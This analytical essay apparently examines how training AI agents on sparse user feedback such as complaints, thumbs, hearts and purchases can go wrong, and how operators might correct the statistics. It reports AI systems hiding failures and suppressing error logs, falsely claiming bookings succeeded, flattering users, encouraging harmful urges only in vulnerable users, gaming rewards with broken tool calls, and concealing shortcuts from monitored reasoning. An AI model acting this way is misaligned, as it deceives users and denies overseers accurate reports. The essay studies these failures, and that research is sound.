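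Acting correctly can sometimes lose the agent the user's approval. A user who asks the agent to post a complaint that includes a neighbour's phone number may flag the agent for leaving the number out, but the neighbour can't flag it for putting the number in. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, analysed the same incentive in human institutions. When complaints from the public are a main form of oversight, officials have a reason to give in to demands they should refuse. For example, someone who is refused a benefit may complain even if the refusal was right, but someone who wrongly receives it has no reason to.

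### What an unflagged task counts as

The reward above treats silence as success. An operator could instead leave unflagged tasks out of training, or treat their outcomes as unknown.

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that when people train a learning program, some stay silent to mean that an action was right and others to mean that it was wrong. Instructions can change what they mean. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which trainers were told how the program would interpret their silence, and the program performed well only when it interpreted silence that way. An agent's operator could tell users the same, but this wouldn't help when users are silent because they haven't noticed a failure.

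**Silence as success.** In the running example, users leave 99,765 tasks unflagged; 93,500 of these succeeded and 6,265 failed. Treating every unflagged task as a success is right 94% of the time, but it gives full reward to 96% of all failures. Published methods make similar assumptions. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) asks a language model to classify users' reactions, and its instructions list simply moving on to the next stage as positive feedback. That is reasonable if users can see whether each stage worked.

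**Silence as missing data.** An operator that drops unflagged tasks and keeps only complaints has only failures to train on, so it also needs a positive signal, such as praise. This can leave very little to learn from. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small shopping agents each night on attempts that simulated users had clearly approved, discarding silence and vague replies. After two weeks, four of five agents scored 53 to 60 out of 100, close to agents trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp links the drop to a shortage of lessons, since the lessons were still mostly correct. Clear approval is also a weak signal when users can't see the result. In simulated customer service, 80% of the approved attempts were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

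Dropping data can also give the agent a way to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer, its coding agent, had called a tool incorrectly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalised for them. Training neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour in a dropped example. On a hard task, it discourages most of what the agent tries, so the dropped behaviour becomes relatively more likely. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures. An operator can't count unflagged tasks as failures, because most of them went well.

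**Silence as unknown.** Some learning programs receive a reward for every action but can't always see it, so they have to assume something about the rewards they haven't seen. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows what can happen if a program assumes the best. In the paper's example, a program can walk to a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which lowers its total reward. It expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it always takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Since it never sees the reward, it never corrects the estimate. In the same way, an agent that assumed its unseen effects on third parties were harmless would never correct that assumption.

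Assuming the worst about unseen results avoids this but rules out good actions. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program choosing between a snake, some gold bars, and an option whose result it can never see. A cautious program takes the gold, although the hidden option may be a treasure chest worth more. If even one reward can never be seen, no method can guarantee finding the best behaviour. An agent that assumed the worst about every harm users can't report might refuse to post anything online.

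A compromise is to give each unflagged task a reward equal to the probability that it succeeded. In the running example, that probability averages about 94%, but giving every unflagged task a reward of 0.94 would leave the agent's incentives unchanged. The reward has to be lower for kinds of work with more hidden failures, and the operator can't identify those from flags alone.

### The reward for not acting

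If users can flag only what an agent does, an agent that does nothing earns the highest possible reward. Composer drifted in this direction. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues say editing would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

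Allowing users to flag unnecessary questions helps, but doesn't give the right balance. Suppose 1% of users flag a question they didn't need. Training then favours asking whenever:

chance of failure × flagging chance for that failure > 1%

If users flag 10% of obvious failures, training favours asking whenever the agent's chance of failing is above 10%. The agent would therefore ask instead of going ahead with a job it could do correctly 70% of the time. If users flag only 1% of silent failures, training favours going ahead even when failure is 99% likely. The same reward can make an agent ask too often when users would see its mistakes and too rarely when they wouldn't.

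People respond to complaints in a similar way. In Los Angeles, formal oversight of the police rose in 1998, after a scandal, and fell again in late 2002. *Drive and Wave* found that arrests relative to crimes fell by 40% when oversight rose and returned to their original level when it fell. The separate Los Angeles Sheriff's Department showed no such change, so a general trend in policing is an unlikely explanation. Some of the missing arrests may have been ones officers shouldn't have made, but arrests fell most, by almost 50%, for narcotics and prostitution, where there is no victim to complain that the police did nothing.

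### A proof about people who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training favours whatever their choices suggest is better. In the paper's model, the person sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about the rest. The training method treats the choices as if the person had seen everything, so it favours the behaviour that looks best.

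For any way of behaving, the average value that people see in it differs from its average true value by their errors in each direction:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one. The left side of the equation is then larger for it, so the right side must be too. People must therefore overestimate it more than they do the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both.

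Lang and colleagues name two failure modes accordingly:

- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate the AI more than they would the best behaviour, and it looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate the AI less, but its true value is lower, because it has paid too much to make a good impression.

In one example, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log might mean that it hid a failed installation or that it never tried. If the person isn't suspicious enough of an empty log, training favours hiding the errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the person dislikes. If the person is too quick to assume that an empty log means the agent skipped the job, training favours turning on detailed logging anyway.

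Turning obvious failures into silent ones is a case of deceptive inflation. In the running example, the true success rate stays at 93.5%, while the share of tasks without a flag rises from 99.77% to 99.86%. In Lang and colleagues' model, people always give feedback, but real users usually don't. The equation still holds for a score based on flags, but part of the "overestimate" comes from users who weren't deceived and saw the failure but didn't report it.

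The proof assumes that what the person sees is fully determined by what happened. It also assumes that the person chooses according to expected value, apart from random errors, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best-looking behaviour exactly. Finally, it assumes that the person judges each example without knowing how the AI usually behaves. Someone who knew that perfectly, and reasoned perfectly, would judge correctly on average even from an empty log. Real users fall between these two cases, and those who have caught an agent hiding errors may become more suspicious.

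The model leaves out anything the AI tells the person directly about its work. Real agents report on their work all the time, and these reports give them another way to mislead. The theorem also doesn't establish how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, or how much is lost when it does.

### Can training allow for what people can't see?

A training method could interpret people's feedback correctly if it accounted for what they believed. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rated it well. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a method could treat this rating as praise for grasping, not hovering, if it accounted for the evaluators' mistake.

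Even knowing exactly what people believe may not be enough to work out what they want from their feedback, because Lang and colleagues show that people with different values can give exactly the same feedback. In their first installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. We can infer from feedback how much people value the two cases on average, but not how much they value each. In the logging example, knowing the person's beliefs would be enough to work out what they wanted.

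Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, instead of complete sequences of events. The ambiguity disappears if the beliefs people would form from everything they might see cover every combination of features that can occur. This condition is hard to meet with flags. If nothing a user sees ever affects whether they think a stranger was harmed, their feedback can't reveal how much they would mind such harm. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of the features people use, and they suggest getting a broad enough set from large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

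Another approach is to check the record that the user didn't see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a monitor that reads everything the agent did and reports suspected deception, and a verifier that checks those reports. A confirmed report lowers the agent's reward. They prove that the agent no longer benefits from deception if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. An imperfect verifier also works if it still scores correct reports above false ones and the remaining penalty is large enough. But this approach works only for failures that the record reveals.

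Operators could also train an agent to admit its failures, but feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, even for the case where all the feedback during training is correct. An honest agent and one that predicts which answer the evaluator will accept give the same answers whenever the evaluator is right, so correct feedback doesn't favour either. They may later give different answers to questions the evaluator gets wrong. The theorem shows only that training can't rule out the dishonest agent, not that it will produce one.

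### When hiding failures stops paying

Expert users may catch failures that others miss. If all users were experts who flagged 8% of silent failures, hiding 1,000 obvious failures would prevent only 20 flags, while fixing 800 would still prevent 80. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for learning from real users, who are "less forgiving" than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a kind of bug report. This holds if users notice the problem, as programmers often do when code doesn't run.

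A few experts aren't enough, though. If one user in ten is an expert and the rest flag 1% of silent failures, the average is 1.7%, and hiding a failure still earns 83% of the reward for fixing it. The experts also protect other users only if the agent treats everyone alike. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models could learn to mislead only the users likely to reward them for it.

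Most operators combine flags with other signals, which helps if those signals detect the failures that users miss. Suppose reviewers check 2% of tasks at random, recognise every failure in them, and count each one as heavily as ten flags. This adds 0.2 to the reward for preventing a failure of any type. Preventing an obvious failure is then worth 0.3 and preventing a delayed harm 0.205, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 20. Fixing 800 obvious failures now earns 240, while hiding 1,000 still earns only 90. Automated tests that catch only crashes would increase the penalty for crashes but leave the reward for preventing silent failures at 0.01, so turning a crash into a plausible wrong answer would be rewarded even more than before.

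Users discover some silent failures later. If waiting a month raised the chance of a silent failure being flagged from 1% to 4%, hiding 1,000 obvious failures would prevent 60 flags and fixing 800 would prevent 80, so training would favour fixing them. But the operator has to wait for those flags and match them to the original tasks. Cursor usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, and its five-hour training cycle is too short to capture problems that take a month to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs and users judge the finished result.

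*RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the wait by showing evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they give feedback. In simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better outcomes for users than immediate feedback did. But evaluators see only the consequences that the simulation includes, and according to the paper, a simple simulation may be inadequate when events unfold over many stages.

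## What happened when models were trained on user feedback

No company seems to have published results from training an agent on complaints alone. The closest cases use other signals, either alongside complaints or in place of them. These signals are praise, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, or approval inferred from what users do, such as keeping a piece of code or buying a product.

### Thumbs in ChatGPT

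OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

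The update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a model that had every change except the ratings, which would be needed to measure how much the ratings contributed.

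Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Both sets of results generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI looks at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

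The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used in training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test. Ratings of Claude have the same weakness, since *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs.

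The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Training on user feedback had probably helped to cause the problem.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would let behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

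### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' reactions. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a small model to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version handled at least a million prompts.

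| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and started saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one in the training data. The version with the high weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. One user typed gibberish several times and got a new goodbye each time.

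Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means going from 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. Over the same range, answers containing "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000 per million. The reward therefore added about 20,800 goodbyes and only 280 hearts per million messages, and most of the people who got a goodbye had not given any of the feedback behind the reward. Flags are just as sparse, so training on them could probably also change how an agent treats many users who never flag anything.

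Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, though this doesn't show that the hearts, or the answers that earned them, kept people coming back. But the predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also tended to give low scores to refusals, even when refusing was right, and removing some of those examples from its training data hardly helped.

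Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading answers from the three versions. To fix the problem, they tried several weights and preferred the moderate one, with which they saw no repeated goodbyes. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Edits and suggestions in Cursor

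Cursor infers the rewards for Composer, its coding agent, from what programmers do, so they don't have to click a button. Before releasing each new version, Cursor runs its own tests to check that Composer hasn't become significantly worse.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, messages in which users sounded dissatisfied fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they come from users doing their own work. The extra speed may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Neither of the first two measures would reveal a silent failure, such as insecure code that runs, because users would keep the code and not complain.

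Composer also learned the two shortcuts described earlier, making broken tool calls and asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor removed both by changing how it scored these behaviors. The first shortcut exploited a rule for cleaning the data, and the second exploited a quirk in the reward formula. Neither depended on fooling users, so an operator could face the same problems even if its users noticed every mistake.

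Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but they expect real users to expose tricks that a simulated test would miss. Composer's questions only partly support this argument, because Cursor noticed them by monitoring how often the agent edited code, not through complaints.

An earlier Cursor model shows how a reward can make a model hold back without making it too timid. Tab suggests code as the user types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

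0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Composer's reward had no such threshold, so asking a question always looked safer than making a risky edit.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from interrupting them less. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before the change (an invented figure), rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

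This works well because users judge every suggestion within moments, so no one has to guess what a lack of feedback means. But the judgment rests on a glance at the code, and a suggestion with a subtle bug still gets full reward if the user accepts it.

### Purchases and comments on JD.com

A purchase is a more demanding sign of approval because it costs the user money. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a model on logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They first rewarded it for ranking highly the product that the customer eventually bought. They then trained it on customers' replies. A language model looked for replies that pointed to a problem, and a copy of the agent that could see the reply guided the agent towards a better answer.

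Only 673 of the 8,249 comments collected were explicit criticism, in which the customer pointed out that the agent had ignored a stated requirement. Most of the others (5,413) gave a requirement the agent could have worked out from the customer's profile, the context or common sense. An operator that counted only explicit criticism would have missed most of this feedback.

In 42% of the conversations held back for testing, the trained model's top-ranked product was the one the customer had bought, up from 27%. That product was in its top ten 89% of the time, up from 61%. A language model judged that the trained model resolved the problem in the customer's comment in 60% of cases, up from about 55%. Training on the purchases produced nearly all of the improvement in ranking, and training on the comments produced most of the improvement in resolving problems.

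All of these tests used old logs, so no customer saw the new answers. The ranking test also included only conversations that had ended in a purchase. When training on comments, Zhang and colleagues discarded cases in which the customer changed the subject or gave up, because they considered these weak evidence of recommendation quality, though in one example they treated no reply and no purchase as a complete rejection. The discarded cases may include the customers the agent served worst.

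That example also shows how a judge can mistake reassurance for a solution. A customer wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day. The original agent recommended sets from brands including NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY, but listed them as arriving the next day. The trained agent recommended sets from the same two brands and mentioned 30-minute delivery, and the judge marked the problem as resolved. If these were the same products, the new answer may have turned an obvious failure into one the customer wouldn't discover until that evening.

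### Comments in ordinary conversations

Outside shopping, there is no purchase to confirm what a comment means. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how much a model could learn from praise and complaints in two large collections of chatbot conversations, one of them WildChat. The researchers used a second language model as a detector to find the feedback. In conversations they had also labelled by hand, this detector found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out contained feedback.

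The researchers trained two small models on this feedback, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, with mixed results. Vicuna-7B hardly changed on a test of short questions and got worse on a test of longer, harder ones. Mistral-7B, which scored much lower before training, improved on both tests, though only slightly on one.

Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some came from people who congratulated the model after getting it to break its own rules. Rewarding the model for that praise would encourage answers that the operator considers failures.

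Liu and colleagues then tried to use what the complaints said. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores on the short questions in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On the harder questions it lowered scores in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they suggest is that the harder questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

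This is consistent with the earlier finding in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that a user's comments help a model correct its answer. A complaint can be very useful for fixing the answer it is about and still be poor training data for other people's tasks.

### When users thank an agent that failed

In a two-week test of Kongsilp's shopping agents, a few misread reactions were enough to ruin an agent. Each agent attempted 30 purchases a day. Each night a separate model, called the feedback sense, used the simulated customers' reactions to choose which attempts the agent would learn from, without seeing whether the purchases had been right.

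Some customers were polite even when the agent failed. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction the highest possible score, with 92% confidence, and the agent learned from the attempt as if it had succeeded.

In three of five runs, the agent was trained on one to three of these polite give-ups on the first night. The next day those agents scored between 0 and 3 out of 100, and they never recovered. At least 96% of the attempts they trained on over the two weeks were failures, because they had stopped buying and so had few successes to learn from. The other two agents reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by agents trained on the true outcomes.

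Kongsilp then built a stricter version that first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict on the result. On the same recorded reactions, the earlier version mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, while the stricter one mistook 1.0%. But the stricter version also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. The runs described earlier used the stricter version. In those runs, the one agent in five that did badly from the start had learned from a single give-up on the first night.

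Early mistakes mattered most because the agents had few other lessons. Across all the simulated shop experiments that used a feedback sense, seven of 20 agents learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven finished at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

A larger model may still misread polite messages. Kongsilp used a model with 32 billion parameters to write and label example reactions, and it labelled half of its own politely unhappy messages and half of its sarcastic ones as approval.

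Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately would not have helped in the customer-service runs mentioned earlier, because the customers who thanked the agent for failures were sincere. The larger of the two agents that Kongsilp tested completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. Its score also fell, to 13%, when it learned from the true outcomes, so the mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

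These agents were tiny by current standards, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps. A few bad lessons may do less damage to a larger model or a more varied skill. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and the instructions for the stricter version included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell. Real customers may be more or less polite, and the results depend on how often customers thank an agent that has failed them.

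### Can feedback teach a model to deceive?

Polite customers can mislead training even when the agent does nothing to influence their feedback. An agent might also learn to elicit misleading feedback. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, simulated users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give a thumbs-down if the agent admitted the error. After several rounds of training, the agent often claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an agent turning obvious failures into silent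 ones. However, the simulated users gave feedback immediately, while a real traveller would eventually discover the lie and might complain then.

The researchers tried to prevent this by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the agent stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

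In another setting, users told the agent about a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up for sound advice, but 2%, described to the agent as gullible or dependent on it, gave one for encouraging the urge. The agent learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The trained agent did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so an operator who relied on those scores might wrongly think the problem had gone.

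Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and used language models to play all the users. They argue that these choices matter less than they seem to, because the agent can find even a small group of users who reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real users give it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with real people, in which 45 paid evaluators judged answers to reading questions within three minutes, or computer programs within ten. After the models were trained, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong work that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% for reading questions and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models invented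 more convincing evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple checks evaluators tended to run.

These results are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (who also co-led the study with simulated thumbs) reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what the study found. They thought the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The evaluators did make more mistakes, but they may have been judging output from a faulty set-up. Even without the bugs, we could learn little about human feedback from the programming experiment, because it rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem rather than for winning a person's approval.

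Something similar happened in a training run at Google that involved no users. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes mentioned them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The run was small and separate from any model that Google released, but it shows how penalising the visible sign of a problem can make the sign less common without fixing the problem.

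### How much of this applies to flags alone

| Case | Feedback | Explicit or inferred | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, with other rewards | Explicit | Real users |
| Meta AI | Hearts, with other rewards | Explicit, positive only | Real users |
| Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Inferred | Real users |
| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Inferred | Real users |
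| JD.com | Purchases and comments | Inferred | Logs of real users |
| Liu and colleagues | Praise and complaints in conversation | Inferred | Logs of real users |
| Kongsilp | Customers' reactions in words | Inferred | Simulated users |
| Williams and colleagues | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Explicit | Simulated users |

Only two of these cases used thumbs-down, and neither tested complaints alone. GPT-4o's training involved several other rewards and changes, and in the other case the simulated users also gave thumbs-up.

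Meta's experiment is the best evidence that a rare reaction from real users can change how a model treats everyone, because the three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. Composer shows that a deployed agent will exploit gaps in its reward. It is still an inference that an agent trained on real users' flags would hide its failures. The inference is based on how the reward is calculated, on evidence that users miss some failures and enjoy others, and on simulations in which agents learned to lie about errors that users couldn't see.

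The effect could be weaker in practice than in those simulations, since companies combine flags with other rewards and test new versions before releasing them. But the published cases are also a biased sample, because companies can only describe the tricks they notice. Flattery, repeated goodbyes and a sudden drop in edits were all conspicuous. An agent that had learned to hide its failures well would look like a success, with fewer complaints and more satisfied users.

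A company could settle the question by applying Meta's design to flags. It would train several versions of the agent with different weights on thumbs-down, randomly assign users to them, and have reviewers check a random sample of tasks from each. If a higher weight reduced flags but not the failures that reviewers found, the agent would be hiding its mistakes or making more of the kinds that users don't report.

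## Correcting the statistics for unequal flagging

If users flag 1% of silent failures, each flag about one stands for roughly 100 such failures. An operator that knows the flagging chance for each type can therefore divide the flags of that type by that chance, a method called inverse probability weighting. In the running example this gives:

200 / 0.10 + 30 / 0.01 + 5 / 0.005 = 2,000 + 3,000 + 1,000 = 6,000

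The 500 failures missing from this total are the harms to third parties, which weighting cannot recover. The total would be the same if there had been 5,000 of them. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025), which uses the method to correct recommendations, states the two conditions for an unbiased estimate: the chances must be correct, and they must be above zero for every relevant case.

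Even with perfectly known chances, the estimates for rarely flagged types are noisy. Five flags could easily have been two or eleven. The 95% range for a count of five (assuming that flags arrive independently, so the count follows a Poisson distribution) is about 1.6 to 11.7, and dividing by 0.005 magnifies the uncertainty along with the count:

| Type of failure | Flags | Weight per flag | Estimated failures | 95% range |
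|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,730 to 2,300 |
| Silent | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2,020 to 4,280 |
| Delayed harm | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 320 to 2,330 |
| Harm to third parties | 0 | None | None | None |

A standard formula shows how much information the unequal weights cost:

effective number of flags = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 6,000² / 520,000 ≈ 69

The total is therefore about as uncertain as one based on 69 equally weighted flags, although the operator has 235. The 95% range for the total is roughly 4,600 to 7,400.

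*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists capping the weights among the partial fixes for this noise. With a cap of 50, the estimate's standard error falls from about 720 to 330, but the estimate itself falls to 3,750, which is much too low.

Wrong estimates of how often users flag failures do more damage than noise because collecting more flags doesn't correct them. If the operator believes that users flag 0.5% of silent failures when they really flag 1%, it will estimate 6,000 silent failures instead of 3,000. If it believes they flag 1.5%, it will estimate 2,000. Both beliefs are off by half a percentage point, but the low one causes three times the error.

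The operator also has to sort failures by whatever determines whether people flag them. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of weights that capture too little. It estimated a figure for all its test cases from only those a model had answered correctly, weighting each by its chance of a correct answer given the number of steps. The weighted estimate was 56.4%, compared with a directly measured figure of 50.7%. Weighting removed only 23% of the original gap.

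### Reweighting feedback by topic

In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan published a correction for sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that doesn't require anyone to check individual answers. It estimates the share of answers that users would find satisfactory, and it has four steps:

1. **Group by topic.** A text encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering program then finds dense groups, such as debugging or creative writing.
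2. **Count.** For each topic, the operator records the number of interactions, the number with feedback and the number with positive feedback.
3. **Estimate each topic's quality.** A Bayesian model combines these counts with prior beliefs about plausible values. It pulls topics with little feedback towards the overall average, so that three angry users don't determine a topic's score.
4. **Average by true topic share.** Each topic counts in proportion to its share of all interactions, not its share of the feedback.

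The last step corrects for some kinds of task getting more feedback than others. Suppose programming makes up 20% of an agent's tasks but 60% of its feedback, and that 30% of programming feedback is positive, against 70% elsewhere. A plain average of the feedback gives 46% positive. Weighting programming and other tasks by their shares of the agent's tasks gives 62%.

The basic version of the method assumes that, within a topic, users are equally likely to give feedback on good and bad answers. This conflicts with the paper's premise that dissatisfied users respond more, unless differences between topics explain the whole gap. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that they may not. For example, people who ask for help with a password may be more likely to leave feedback when they are frustrated.

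Take a topic with 1,000 answers, 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The basic version would put its quality at about 44%, but very different situations fit the same counts:

| Satisfactory answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 16 | 20 |

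There are three unknowns and only two counts, so more feedback of the same kind can't show which row is right. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add outside knowledge about how users respond. Their preferred version lets satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates, and lets both rates vary by topic. It starts by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with a fairly wide margin around each figure.

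### How well the topic method worked

To test the method on answers of known quality, they took 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. The clustering program found 18 topics, and they dropped the 49% of answers it left unassigned. They then simulated users' responses. Satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were between one and ten times as likely to respond.

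The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. These were the estimates:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of feedback | 26.2% | |
| Inverse weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
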